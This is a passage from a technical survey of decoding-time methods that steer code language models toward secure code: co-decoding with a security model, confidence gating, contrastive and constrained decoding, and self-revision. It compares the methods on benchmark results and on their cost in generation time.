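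Two experiments could distinguish between the main explanations. Adding DeepGuard's token scores to the original Seed-Coder-8B would show whether the bias needs the trained weights. Enlarging SPARK's bias to the size of DeepGuard's and testing it on the same model and tasks would show whether SPARK's bias was too weak or pointed in the wrong direction.

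## How do methods that intervene at every step work?

DeepGuard's bias favours the same tokens throughout an answer, regardless of the code the model writes. Other methods decide again at every token how to steer the model. Some let a second model propose the token, some enforce written rules, and one lets the model repair code it has already written.

### Co-decoding with a small security model

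*CoSec* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) runs a small security model alongside the main one. It uses the smallest model of the same family, such as the 350-million-parameter CodeGen for the 6.1-billion-parameter version, because both models must divide text into the same tokens. *CoSec* trains the small model with LoRA on 710 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from SVEN's dataset. The small model learns to predict the secure version of the tokens that a repair changed, while a KL penalty keeps its predictions on all other tokens close to those of an unmodified model.

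Let B(x) be the main model's probability for token x and S(x) the security model's. At each step, the software does the following:

1. Run both models on the text so far.
2. Draw a candidate token x from the security model's probabilities.
3. Accept the candidate if min(1, B(x)/S(x)) is above a threshold, 0.3 by default.
4. Otherwise, discard it and draw a token from the main model.

The main model's weights stay the same, and the software needs only its probabilities.

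Suppose again that the main model gives `os` 80% and `subprocess` 20%, while the security model gives `subprocess` 60% and `os` 40%. If the security model proposes `subprocess`, the ratio is 0.20/0.60, or 0.33. If it proposes `os`, the ratio is 0.80/0.40, which the formula caps at 1. The software accepts either proposal, so the probability of `subprocess` rises from 20% to 60%.

A security model that gives the right answer a higher probability does worse. If it gives `subprocess` 90%, the ratio falls to 0.22, so the software rejects that proposal and draws from the main model, which picks `os` 80% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the security model proposes `os`, which passes. The overall probability of `subprocess` is therefore 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, slightly less than the 20% it would have without the security model.

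| Security model's probability for `subprocess` | B/S | Accepted? | Final probability of `subprocess` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.67 | yes | 30% |
| 60% | 0.33 | yes | 60% |
| 70% | 0.29 | no | 14% |
| 90% | 0.22 | no | 18% |

The ratio in this test measures whether the main model also gives the proposed token a reasonable probability. Li and colleagues describe the test as a check that the security model is confident relative to the main model, but dividing by S(x) makes the ratio smaller as the security model's confidence grows. Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up large models, uses the same ratio to keep the output faithful to the large model when a small model drafts the tokens. A security method, however, has to depart from the main model when the main model favors insecure code.

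CoSec still made code more secure in Li and colleagues' own tests, probably because the two models seldom disagree as sharply as in the last rows of the table. At a temperature of 0.4, the SVEN security rate rose from 56.0% to 66.1% for CodeGen-2.7B and from 71.7% to 74.9% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The share of HumanEval tasks solved at the first attempt fell from 12.9% to 10.1% for CodeGen and from 43.7% to 38.5% for DeepSeek. With 100 attempts per task, however, DeepSeek's share rose from 80.7% to 85.1%, which suggests that the second model made the output more varied. Li and colleagues measured security and correctness on different tasks, so these figures don't show how many programs were both correct and secure.

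The threshold trades security against correctness. When Li and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, CodeGen-2.7B's security rate fell from 75.9% to 60.4%, while its HumanEval results improved. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's security rate fell from 76.8% to 62.1%, well below its 71.7% without CoSec. A high threshold can reverse the security model's influence as well as weaken it, because the ratio test can reject confident secure proposals while accepting insecure ones that the main model already favours, as in the 70% and 90% rows.

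On four weakness types absent from the training data, the security rate rose in nine of twelve combinations of model and weakness. In one of the exceptions, CodeGen-2.7B's rate fell from 69.8% to 47.9% on tasks about file permissions.

### Why an unsure security model gets its way

Hu and colleagues prove that the rule also fails when the security model is unsure. For a fixed B(x), a lower S(x) can only raise the ratio, so the less confident the security model is in a token, the more easily the software accepts it. They test this on CoSec+ (2025), a successor to CoSec that keeps the acceptance rule but first trains the small model to imitate the large one, so that it writes more working code.

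The extreme case is a security model that knows nothing about the current context and gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens, S(x) is 1/V, and the software accepts any token for which

B(x) > 0.3/V.

For a vocabulary of 100,000, that means any token with a probability above 0.0003%. The chance that the software writes a randomly chosen token is the share of the vocabulary above this threshold. If the main model is nearly certain and only 50 tokens exceed the threshold, the chance is 0.05%. If the main model is unsure too and 20,000 tokens exceed it, one step in five produces a random token.

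Real security models are never this uninformative, but the effect grows gradually as their predictions become more uniform. Hu and colleagues expect the most damage where both models are uncertain, which is common in unfamiliar code. A simple safeguard would be to apply nucleus sampling to the main model's probabilities before the test, so that tokens outside the nucleus would have zero probability and never pass.

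### A gate for the security model

As described earlier, CoGate lets the security model influence a token only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, τ. This check comes before the ratio test. Hu and colleagues define the two measures of confidence as follows:

- **Top probability:** the probability of the security model's most likely token.
- **Normalised entropy:** 1 − H/ln V, where H is the entropy of its predictions. This is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and 1 if one token is certain.

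The same threshold has very different effects with the two measures. At τ = 0.6, the first gate closes whenever no token has a probability above 60%. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the entropy gate closes only if H exceeds 0.4 × ln 100,000, or about 4.6, the entropy of an even choice among 100 tokens. An even choice between two tokens would therefore close the first gate but easily pass the entropy gate.

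Hu and colleagues tested both gates on CWEval. The table shows Func-Sec@10, the percentage chance that at least one of ten attempts is both correct and secure.

| Model | Original | CoSec+ | CoGate, top probability | CoGate, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 27.5 | 30.8 | 32.6 | 33.1 |
| CodeGen-6.1B | 34.6 | 36.8 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| StarCoder-1B | 27.9 | 31.0 | 29.6 | 33.3 |
| StarCoder-7B | 29.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 35.2 |
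| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 30.2 | 33.4 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 41.0 | 44.2 | 49.4 | 56.8 |

The entropy gate beat CoSec+ on all six models. The headline gain of 12.6 points comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, while four of the other five models gained less than three points. Even with Qwen, only 19.8% of single answers were both correct and secure, up from 13.6%.

The lenient gate did better than the strict one here, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from blocking the security model when its predictions are very uncertain. CWEval suits such a gate because the small training set barely covers many of the benchmark's languages and weaknesses. On the familiar weaknesses in SVEN's tests, Qwen's security rate was 69.6% originally, 68.0% with CoSec+ and 70.5% with the entropy gate. On the same tests, StarCoder-1B did much worse with the entropy gate (37.7%) than with CoSec+ (56.4%).

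The entropy gate helps less at low temperatures for the same reason. Its lead over CoSec+ averaged 1.7 points across the six models at a temperature of 0.4 and 8.4 points at 1.0. A low temperature concentrates the security model's predictions on a few tokens, so the gate is nearly always open. The gate would probably make even less difference at DeepGuard's setting of 0.1.

CoGate keeps the ratio test, so it solves only half of the problem. If the security model gives `subprocess` a probability of 90%, its proposal passes the gate, but the software still rejects it. Accepting confident proposals more readily than hesitant ones would require a different formula.

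### Testing the effect of a single token

Changing one token can alter everything after it, so it is hard to tell from finished programs whether a particular intervention helped. Hu and colleagues therefore forked generation at single tokens. They let StarCoder-7B write programs on its own, kept the partial texts, and continued each one from selected points in three ways: with co-decoding where the security model was confident, with co-decoding where it was not, and with the main model's preferred token.

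They generated 25 continuations from each fork, using the same settings and random seeds for all three branches, and ran CWEval's tests on them. The value of an intervention is the share of its continuations that were correct and secure, minus the same share for the main model's token.

With a confidence threshold of 0.1, interventions did more harm than good on average. The benefit peaked at a threshold of about 0.6 and disappeared above 0.9, where the security model rarely intervened. Interventions had erratic effects when the security model's confidence was low.

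The fork test is more direct evidence for the gate than the benchmark scores are, because the branches share everything up to the fork. However, it covers only one pair of models, and its result does not fit well with the main results. In the fork test, co-decoding without a gate did worse than the main model alone, whereas on whole programs CoSec+ improved StarCoder-7B from 29.6% to 32.8%.

### Contrastive decoding

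Contrastive decoding also compares two sets of predictions, but it adds their difference to the logits instead of choosing between two tokens. DExperts, a 2021 method that Hu and colleagues count among co-decoding's relatives, adjusts a model's logits with an expert and an "anti-expert". For security, the expert would favour secure code and the anti-expert vulnerable code. If their logits for token v are s(v) and u(v), and α sets the strength, the main model's logit z(v) becomes

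z(v) + α(s(v) − u(v)).

The second term is a logit bias that the software recomputes at every token. Unlike DeepGuard's bias, it can penalise a token in one place and favour it in another. It also has no fixed limit such as 7.4 to 1, because it can grow as large as the difference between the two models' predictions.

SCoDE applies this idea to secure code. Wang and colleagues say it trains a steering matrix at the layer that turns hidden states into logits, then uses the matrix in contrastive decoding. If the software multiplies such a matrix by the current hidden state, the bias changes with the context and doesn't require a full second model.

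Wang and colleagues tested SCoDE, CoSec and DeepGuard on the 17 main scenarios of CodeGuard+, at a temperature of 0.1. The table gives sec-pass@1 for four of their models.

| Method | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | DeepSeek 1.3B | DeepSeek 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.5% | 60.0% | 57.6% | 66.1% |
| CoSec | 63.5% | 62.2% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| SCoDE | 76.5% | 70.1% | 64.2% | 61.9% |
| DeepGuard | 80.5% | 73.4% | 69.6% | 68.7% |

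CoSec's average is slightly below the original models', much as in Huang and colleagues' comparison, so intervening at every token doesn't guarantee better results than a bias fixed at the prompt. The low temperature may be part of the reason. If the software sharpens both models' probabilities before the ratio test, a main model with a 4 to 1 preference for `os` gives `subprocess` almost no probability, and the software rejects any confident proposal of it. But Li and colleagues measured gains of 0.6 to 14.6 points at a temperature of 0.1, so low temperature can't fully explain the result.

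SCoDE improved three of the four models, but it also broke some programs. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 89.2% of the working programs were secure, the highest share of any method Wang and colleagues tested on that model. However, only 69.4% of all the programs worked, down from 87.8%.

### Required and forbidden phrases

Constrained decoding replaces the security model with written rules. Fu and colleagues gave each CodeGuard+ prompt a list of phrases that the program must contain, phrases that it must not contain, or both:

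| Task | Required | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Return an image the visitor names | `send_from_directory` | `send_file`, `os.path.join` |
| Allocate memory and set a field | `if (p == NULL)` | none |
| Add up sales figures | `uint64_t` | none |
| Load data in YAML format | `yaml.safe_load` | `yaml.load` |
| Save data from a buffer that is later freed | none | `buffer` |

Fu and colleagues say an undergraduate course in security is enough preparation for writing these rules. For 42 of the 91 prompts, the rule just names a safe library function. For checks on an array index, they use a template and fill in the variable names from the prompt. The developer still has to know which weakness the code is likely to have and how to fix it.

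Forbidding a phrase is fairly easy during ordinary generation, because the software can block a token that would complete it. Requiring one is harder. The phrase must appear somewhere, but the model may never reach a point where its first token is likely. Fu and colleagues solve this with constrained beam sampling, which develops 25 partial programs, called beams, in parallel. At each step, the software does three things:

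1. It extends the beams with tokens drawn from the model's probabilities, avoiding those that might lead to a forbidden phrase.
2. It makes further copies and forces the next token of a required phrase onto them, such as `if`, then the opening parenthesis, then `p`.
3. It sorts all these candidates by how much of the required phrases they contain, and picks the most probable ones from each group until it has 25 again.

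The sorting keeps forced beams in the search. Without it, a program with an unexpected `if` would drop out before the phrase was complete, because it is at first less probable than the other candidates. Some finished programs still lack a required phrase. Fu and colleagues discard these and generate more, up to 100 per prompt, until they have ten that satisfy every rule.

Their other technique adapts MuCoLa, a method for ordinary text, and works on the whole program at once. It represents each token of the answer y as a vector and repeatedly adjusts all the vectors to lower an "energy":

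E(y) = −ln P(y) + Σ λᵢ(fᵢ(y) − εᵢ) + Σ λⱼ(εⱼ − fⱼ(y))

The first term is low for text to which the model assigns high probability. The function f is low if a phrase is present, and ε is the cutoff for counting it as present. The first sum covers the required phrases and the second the forbidden ones. Each weight λ grows while the program breaks the corresponding rule, so the penalty for breaking it keeps increasing. Each adjustment includes random noise, so the result is a sample and can differ between runs.

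The whole-program view should be an advantage, because a partial program that hasn't yet checked its input might still do so later. In practice, the method broke too many programs. Fu and colleagues ran it on StarCoder2-3B, the only one of their models it was compatible with:

| Decoding method | pass@1 | sec-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 70.8% | 38.9% |
| Beam sampling without rules | 77.6% | 46.1% |
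| Constrained beam sampling | 70.8% | 59.6% |
| Energy-based sampling | 46.1% | 39.6% |

Energy-based sampling handled phrases of many tokens poorly and mixed up similar punctuation, such as square brackets and parentheses. The position of a phrase also matters more in code than in prose. For example, a check for a null pointer is useless after the program has used the pointer.

Constrained beam sampling worked well on all six unmodified open models, which ranged from 2.7 to 34 billion parameters. Their average sec-pass@1 rose from 41.0% with nucleus sampling to 57.9%. About five of the 17 points gained came from beam sampling, which reached 46.0% without any rules. The rules added the other twelve but lowered the share of working programs from 77.0% to 70.3%. GPT-4's sec-pass@1 without rules was 47.5%.

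Rules also need no training data, so they can cover any weakness someone can describe. On 58 prompts about weaknesses not in SVEN's training data, CodeGen-2.7B with rules reached 44.3%, compared with 27.9% for the SVEN-hardened version of the same model with beam sampling.

Newer comparisons provide little evidence of how well this approach performs. It came second to DeepGuard on average in Huang and colleagues' tests, and Wang and colleagues didn't include it in theirs.

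### A hard rule and a soft bias

Blocking a token is the same as giving it a logit bias of minus infinity for one step, so the model can't choose it however probable it was before. A model that gives `os` 1,000 times the probability of `subprocess` would still write `os` nearly every time under DeepGuard's bias, but never under a rule that forbids it.

A hard rule applies even when it blocks safe code. A program that has to avoid the word `buffer` can't use a variable of that name, even safely. With a soft bias, the model can still generate a token that the context strongly favors, whether or not the resulting code is secure.

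Rules also block only the forms they list. For the directory listing task, Fu and colleagues forbid inserting the visitor's text into a string with a plus sign, a percent sign or `format`. Their list omits f-strings, so the insecure f-string version of the program satisfies every rule for the task. Blocking a model's preferred insecure form moves its probability to the remaining options in proportion to their original values, so another insecure form may well become the most likely. A bias has the same weakness, but DeepGuard's table covers the whole vocabulary and penalises the start of an f-string.

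Requiring a phrase can ensure that the program includes a check it would otherwise omit, which no fixed bias can do reliably. DeepGuard can make `if` and `NULL` more likely at every step, but it doesn't track whether the program already contains the check. Constrained beam sampling does track this, but it can't ensure that the check is in the right place or that the program responds sensibly when the check fails.

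### Repairing code already written

All the methods so far influence tokens before the model writes them. Once a model has written an insecure line, later tokens tend to build on it, as when an f-string command leads to `shell=True`. Beam search can recover by switching to another partial program, but only if a better one is still among the 25.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, train a model to edit its own earlier code. They add five special tokens to the vocabulary. One starts a revision, two mark the beginning and end of the code to be replaced, and two mark the beginning and end of the replacement. A revision takes place in four stages:

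1. While writing a program, the model produces the token that starts a revision.
2. It repeats the faulty passage. The software blocks every token that would make this differ from a passage already in the program.
3. It writes the replacement.
4. A separate program, the renderer, finds the last occurrence of the faulty passage and swaps in the replacement. The model then continues from there.

The model still only appends tokens to a text. The renderer turns that text into the edited program and hides the revision from the user.

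The second stage uses constrained decoding with a rule that nobody has to write by hand. Without the rule, the model quoted nonexistent passages in 36 of 355 cases. Yang and colleagues also tried having the model give line numbers, but it often miscounted and sometimes pointed past the end of the function.

One of their examples is a C function that joins a message's header and body:

```c
char *buf = malloc(256);
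strcpy(buf, m->header);
strcat(buf, ": ");
strcat(buf, m->data);
```

A long message overflows the 256 bytes. After writing these lines, the model started a revision and changed the first one to

```c
char *buf = malloc(strlen(m->header) + strlen(m->data) + 3);
```

The extra three bytes hold the colon, the space and the end marker. The repaired function still doesn't check whether the allocation succeeded.

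A logit bias could not have enlarged the buffer at that point, because a bias changes only the next token and the model had written the buffer size, 256, four lines earlier. That size became dangerous only when the model went on to copy text of unknown length, so it was not clearly wrong when the model wrote it. A bias could still have favoured a safer copying function in the later lines.

### How well revision works

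Yang and colleagues trained their model on about 1,000 C and C++ functions from fixes for publicly registered vulnerabilities. They kept only fixes that changed one passage in one function, because larger fixes often include unrelated edits. A version trained on more than 8,000 examples wrote code that was no more secure and revised it more often. They also mixed in ordinary programming tasks so that the model wouldn't revise harmless code.

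They tested three models on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta that uses static checkers to look for insecure code. The table shows the share of secure programs, averaged over six languages, and includes SafeCoder and ProSec for comparison. ProSec trains a model to prefer secure answers to insecure ones.

| Model | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.24% | 73.33% | 71.68% | 75.65% |
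| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.83% | 71.30% | 70.98% | 75.84% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 76.58% | 77.77% | 75.98% | 78.05% |

Revision had the highest average for all three models, although its lead over SafeCoder on CodeLlama was negligible. Much of the skill carried over to languages that were not in the revision training. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 75.2% to 81.6% in Python, for example, but CodeLlama fell from 76.1% to 72.7% in Java.

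Training on repaired code accounts for only a small part of the gain. Yang and colleagues trained another version of Qwen2.5-7B on the same repaired functions but without the revisions, so it learned to write secure code directly. The share of its C code that was secure rose from 64.4% to 66.5%, compared with 73.8% for the version that could revise. In C++, the share rose from 76.0% to 78.2% without revisions and to 83.5% with them. It seems to take fewer examples to teach a model to fix a flaw than to teach it to avoid writing one.

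CyberSecEval 2 doesn't test whether the programs work, so a revision that removed a flaw by breaking the program could count as a success. Two other results make widespread damage unlikely. All three models solved slightly more HumanEval tasks in C and C++ on the first attempt after training than before. Only four of the 322 CyberSecEval programs that Qwen2.5-7B revised stopped parsing after the revision, though a program that parses can still do the wrong thing.

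The model revised 19% of its CyberSecEval programs but only one HumanEval program, so it distinguishes risky tasks from harmless ones far better than DeepGuard's prompt score seems to. It is less precise within a risky program, since about a third of the revisions in the 40 revised samples that Yang and colleagues inspected only tidied the code.

Revision depends on the model detecting its own mistake, because the token that starts a revision competes with ordinary code tokens and gets a low probability when the model detects no flaw. Yang and colleagues added a logit bias to that token alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, a strong bias raised the share of secure code by only 1.4 percentage points while the model generated about 1.5 times as many tokens, and a still larger bias made the output collapse. The method also has more difficulty with flaws that need changes in several places, since each revision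 replaces a single passage.

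## What does checking during generation cost?

DeepGuard scores the prompt once and keeps the same bias for the whole program. Huang and colleagues also built a version that refreshes the bias every k tokens by rerunning the security analyzer on the prompt and the code written so far. They timed both versions on 300-token programs. The last column gives the added time per extra scoring.

| Tokens between scorings | Scorings | Time | Added time | Cost of each extra scoring |
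|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1 | 6.886 s | – | – |
| 64 | 5 | 9.550 s | 38.7% | 0.67 s |
| 16 | 19 | 20.366 s | 195.8% | 0.75 s |
| 4 | 75 | 63.723 s | 825.4% | 0.77 s |
| 1 | 300 | 239.097 s | 3,372.2% | 0.78 s |

Huang and colleagues report only times for this experiment, with no security scores for any interval, so we don't know whether re-scoring makes the code safer.

### The price of one re-scoring

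An ordinary token takes 6.886/300, or about 0.023 seconds. One re-scoring takes about 0.75 seconds, as long as writing 33 tokens. For a program of L tokens, the total time in seconds is therefore roughly

t = 0.023 L + 0.75 (⌈L/k⌉ − 1),

where ⌈L/k⌉ is the number of scorings, rounded up. For 300 tokens, the formula comes within 4% of all five measured times. Each re-scoring adds about 11% to the ordinary running time, so a developer who can accept a tenth more waiting can afford about one refresh, halfway through the program.

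The formula may not hold for much longer programs. If re-scoring takes longer on longer text, the average of 0.75 seconds applies only to programs of this length. The table can't show whether it does, because in every row re-scoring happens after an average of 150 to 160 generated tokens.

When the delay occurs also matters to the user. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on timing attacks against shared caches, divides the wait into the time to the first token and the gaps between later tokens. Scoring only the prompt lengthens the time to the first token. With a refresh every 64 tokens, code would appear for about a second and a half and then pause for most of a second. If the refresh ran at every token, each token would take 0.8 seconds to appear.

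Huang and colleagues recommend scoring the code every 64 tokens as a practical compromise. But 64 tokens can cover several lines, so the model can start and finish an insecure command between two scorings.

### Why is re-scoring so slow?

The analyzer itself needs little computation. For a text of C tokens and a model with d layers and hidden states of h numbers, Huang and colleagues estimate the model's own work at 24dh²C operations. They estimate the work of combining the hidden states from N layers at 4(2N + 1)h²C and leave out the small network that produces the scores. The ratio of the two is

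(2N + 1)/(6d).

For four of Seed-Coder-8B's 32 layers, this is 9/192, or 4.7%. The overhead they measured was only 2.07%.

The DeepGuard paper attributes the difference between its calculated and measured values to hardware optimisations, but its formula seems to count part of the work twice. Multiplying a vector by an h × h matrix takes about 2h² operations. For each token, DeepGuard does this once for the query and twice for each of the N layers, to get a key and a value. The total is 2(2N + 1)h², half of the paper's figure, which lowers the ratio to 2.3%, close to the measured value.

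If time grows in proportion to computation, analysing every token should add only about a millisecond to each 23-millisecond step, even at 4.7% overhead. That would be about 0.3 seconds for the whole program, whereas re-scoring at every token added 232 seconds.

The most likely explanation is that the software reprocesses the entire text each time it re-scores, instead of using the cache. With a 100-token prompt and a 300-token program, re-scoring at every token would mean processing about 75,000 tokens in addition to the ordinary 400. This extra processing grows roughly with the square of the program's length, so a program twice as long would add more than three times as many extra tokens.

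But reprocessing alone probably doesn't account for 0.75 seconds. A model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text because it can process all the existing tokens in parallel. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives typical times of 10 to 100 milliseconds to process a prompt and 5 to 50 milliseconds to generate one token. At 10 to 100 milliseconds each, 299 extra passes would take 3 to 30 seconds and increase the total time by 43% to 434%, far less than the measured 3,372%.

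The rest may come from the implementation. For example, the software might reprocess the text to rebuild the cache after each scoring, or compute logits for every position when the analyzer needs only the hidden states. These are guesses, because Huang and colleagues don't describe their implementation in that much detail.

### Scoring each token only once

DeepGuard could refresh its bias at every token without reprocessing earlier ones. A token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the program grows. The analyzer scores each token using only the token itself and its hidden states in four layers, so the score doesn't change either and needs to be computed only once.

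The model already computes these hidden states when it processes the latest token to predict the next one. The software could pass them to the analyzer at that moment and update the average score:

s̄ₙ = s̄ₙ₋₁ + (sₙ − s̄ₙ₋₁)/n

Here sₙ is the score of the nth token, counting from the start of the prompt, and s̄ₙ is the average up to that point. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as re-scoring the whole text would give. The cache stores only keys and values, so the software must store two more numbers, the average and the token count. Updating the bias then takes one multiplication per vocabulary token.

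By this estimate, generating a 300-token program with a new bias at every token would take about 7.2 seconds instead of 239. Re-scoring at every step seems to be "prohibitively expensive", as Huang and colleagues call it, only in the version they timed.

A per-token score that takes little compute would also let us replace the plain average, which barely changes when a long text contains a few dangerous tokens.

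*AERIC* (2026), a monitor for harmful dialogue, instead uses an exponential moving average, in which recent tokens count most:

mₙ = 0.3 gₙ + 0.7 mₙ₋₁,

where gₙ is the newest score. If DeepGuard used this rule, five new tokens that each score 0 would bring the average down from 0.7 to 0.12 and raise the bias's multiplier from 0.30 to 0.88. The bias would then respond within a single line of code. It would respond just as strongly if the analyzer misjudged five harmless tokens, so this version would need a more reliable analyzer.

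### What monitors of this kind cost in practice

Researchers have measured the cost of reading a model's hidden states while it writes, though for purposes other than secure code. The clearest comparison comes from tests of *AERIC* on Qwen3-8B with 63 harmful prompts. The monitor reads one layer's hidden state at every token without running the model again. The tests compare it with separate safety models that judge the text.

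| Monitor | Added time |
|---|---|
| AERIC, reading the model's own hidden states | 2.34% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate model built to judge text as it appears | 79.40% |
| ShieldGemma-9B, run again on the growing text | 158.73% |
| WildGuard, run again on the growing text | 216.74% |

The two systems that rerun on the growing text have overheads within the 43% to 434% range estimated above. This supports the suspicion that something besides reprocessing slows DeepGuard's re-scoring.

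The probe in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* has an even lower measured time. It combines hidden states from all of a model's layers and takes 0.35 milliseconds on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 milliseconds on a 70-billion-parameter model. It runs only once, after the prompt. Running it at each of 300 tokens on the smaller model would add about a tenth of a second.

A monitor can also use the whole text while adding little time. *ROM* (2026), a method for cutting short needlessly long reasoning, runs a small detector at every step that processes information from all the earlier tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the detector takes 0.108 milliseconds when the text has about 1,000 tokens and 0.162 milliseconds at about 16,000, at most 0.42% of the step's time. It keeps its own cache of 4 kibibytes per token, compared with the model's 144.

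*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) reuses the small module that many recent models already have for drafting several tokens ahead, which the main model then verifies. It adds one or more trained vectors to the end of the text and treats the module's response to them as a classification. The module has already cached its keys and values for the text, so each additional classifier adds less than 1% to the model's computation. A separate classifier for each of the nine weakness types in DeepGuard's training data would therefore add less than 9%.

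A check that needs little computation can still be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues hid personal information in half of a set of long documents and trained three classifiers to detect it. A small network given the average of all the hidden states was right 72% of the time. Their own method and another that examined each position separately were right on all 100 test documents. DeepGuard falls between the two approaches because it scores each token, then averages the scores. Recognising a vulnerability is harder than finding a name or an address. Wiryadi's probes rated a vulnerable function as riskier than its repaired version in only 61% to 67% of real cases.

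A lightweight monitor could also trigger a slower step. When ROM's detector fires, the software returns to an earlier point in the text and continues from there. A code generator could similarly delete its last line and rewrite it with a stronger bias. Rewriting a 20-token line would take about half a second at DeepGuard's ordinary speed, which is less time than one of its re-scorings takes. A false alarm would waste that half second, and the rewritten line could be worse than the original.

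### What other methods add

Huang and colleagues also measured how long each method takes to write 20 tokens, averaged over five runs. The first row of the table gives the original model's time, and the other rows give each method's time as a multiple of it.

| Method | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | DeepSeek 1.3B | DeepSeek 6.7B | Seed 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.033 s | 0.056 s | 0.019 s | 0.060 s | 0.085 s |
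| SVEN | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| DeepGuard | 1.07 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| Constrained decoding | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| CoSec | 1.54 | 1.26 | 2.12 | 2.31 | 1.96 |

The result for Seed-Coder-8B must be partly a measurement problem, since adding a bias can't make a model 25% faster. The original model's time also varied most between runs. SafeCoder, which changes only the weights, took 0.060 seconds on the same model. DeepGuard takes 1.07 times as long as SafeCoder, and CoSec takes 2.8 times as long.

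On the other four models, DeepGuard's overhead is between −1% and 11%, and at most 3.3 milliseconds. The overhead matters less for longer programs because DeepGuard scores the prompt only once.

Co-decoding with CoSec takes 1.3 to 2.3 times as long as generating with the original model, according to Huang and colleagues' table. It takes more than twice as long on only two of the five models, although they write that it makes generation two to three times slower on all of them.

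Li and colleagues, who developed CoSec, measured much smaller delays. Across six combinations of models, generating 20 tokens took 2% to 27% longer. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the time rose from 0.64 to 0.81 seconds, or 27%, compared with 131% in Huang and colleagues' test. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, it rose by 10%, compared with Huang and colleagues' 112%.

The setup may explain part of this difference. On the 1.3B model, CoSec's security model is as large as the main one, so running one after the other should roughly double the time, as Huang and colleagues found. An increase of 10% is plausible only if the models run at the same time, and Li and colleagues describe them as working synchronously. This keeps the delay short, but the hardware still has to run two models. Li and colleagues recommend the smallest available security model, because a large one such as CodeGen-6.1B makes responses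 much slower.

CoSec's co-decoding intervenes at every token, but its overhead is far below DeepGuard's 3,372%. Both of its models keep a cache, so each processes only the newest token at each step.

On the four models with plausible timings, constrained decoding takes 1.0 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary generation. These ratios probably understate the time needed to get a usable program, because Fu and colleagues' method develops 25 partial programs at once and discards finished ones that break a rule. If only half of the finished programs satisfy the rules, each usable one takes twice as long as the table shows.

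A fixed logit bias on its own adds very little computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it takes 100,000 additions per generated token, compared with the roughly 16 billion operations that a model with eight billion parameters already needs. Xu and colleagues timed SPARK on 142 test tasks with and without the bias, using the same prompt cue. Over twelve combinations of model and language, the total was 4,571 seconds without the bias and 4,520 with it, so any slowdown is smaller than the variation between runs. The bias is computed once for each model and language, which takes between 19 and 140 seconds.

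SPARK's prompt cue can add far more time than its bias, because the model has to process the cue for every task. With CodeLlama-7B in C++, the whole test took about 9 minutes with no CWE entries in the prompt and 44 minutes with 100, though SPARK uses only three by default.

### Two very different speeds

Huang and colleagues' two sets of timings give inconsistent generation speeds. In the 20-token test, Seed-Coder-8B with DeepGuard took 0.0644 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds per token. In the 300-token test, each token took 23 milliseconds, seven times as long. They don't name the model used in the 300-token test, but even the slowest model in the 20-token test was several times faster per token.

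Batching is a plausible explanation. A GPU can generate several programs at once in little more time than it takes to generate one, because it reads the model's weights from memory once per step and uses them for all the programs. If Huang and colleagues divided the total time by the number of programs, a batch of about seven would explain the gap.

The hardware also makes 3 milliseconds hard to explain without batching. Huang and colleagues used A800 GPUs, which can read about two terabytes per second from memory. A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so a single GPU needs at least 8 milliseconds to read it once. When generating a single program, the GPU must do this for every token unless it uses a shortcut such as drafting tokens ahead.

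The 20-token test gives another reason to doubt that scoring a text has to take 0.75 seconds. DeepGuard scores the prompt in this test too, yet it added at most 3.3 milliseconds per program. Even if that figure is an average over a batch of seven, scoring all seven prompts took at most about 23 milliseconds.

Percentages from the two tests therefore aren't directly comparable. Batching reduces the time per program but may not reduce the time for an added operation by the same factor, so the same method can have a small overhead in one setup and a large one in another.

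### Spending the same time on more programs

A user could instead spend the re-scoring time generating several programs and choosing the best. At the measured speeds, one run with a fresh bias at every token takes as long as 35 ordinary runs. Re-scoring every 4 tokens takes as long as about nine ordinary runs, and every 16 tokens as long as three. The ordinary runs can also share a batch, so the user might wait little longer for 35 programs than for one. Batching can't remove the delay from re-scoring, because each token has to wait until the previous one has been scored.

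If the runs were independent, a few would be enough. Let p be the chance that one program is both correct and secure. The chance that at least one of n programs is both would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

On Seed-Coder-8B, DeepGuard's p is 80.7%. Two programs would raise the chance to 96.3% and three to 99.3%.

At a temperature of 0.1, however, repeated runs are often nearly identical. An average of 80.7% over 17 scenarios could mean that the model always succeeds on 13, never succeeds on three, and succeeds 72% of the time on the last. Thirty-five runs would then solve 14 of the 17 scenarios, or 82.4%, barely above the 80.7% average for one run.

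The table shows the share of HumanEval tasks that DeepGuard, with its bias on, solved within a given number of attempts. These results give a rough idea of how much extra runs help, although they measure only whether programs work.

| Model | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 56.0% | 62.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 24.5% | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.6% |
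| Seed-Coder-8B | 72.1% | 77.4% | 79.2% | 81.0% |

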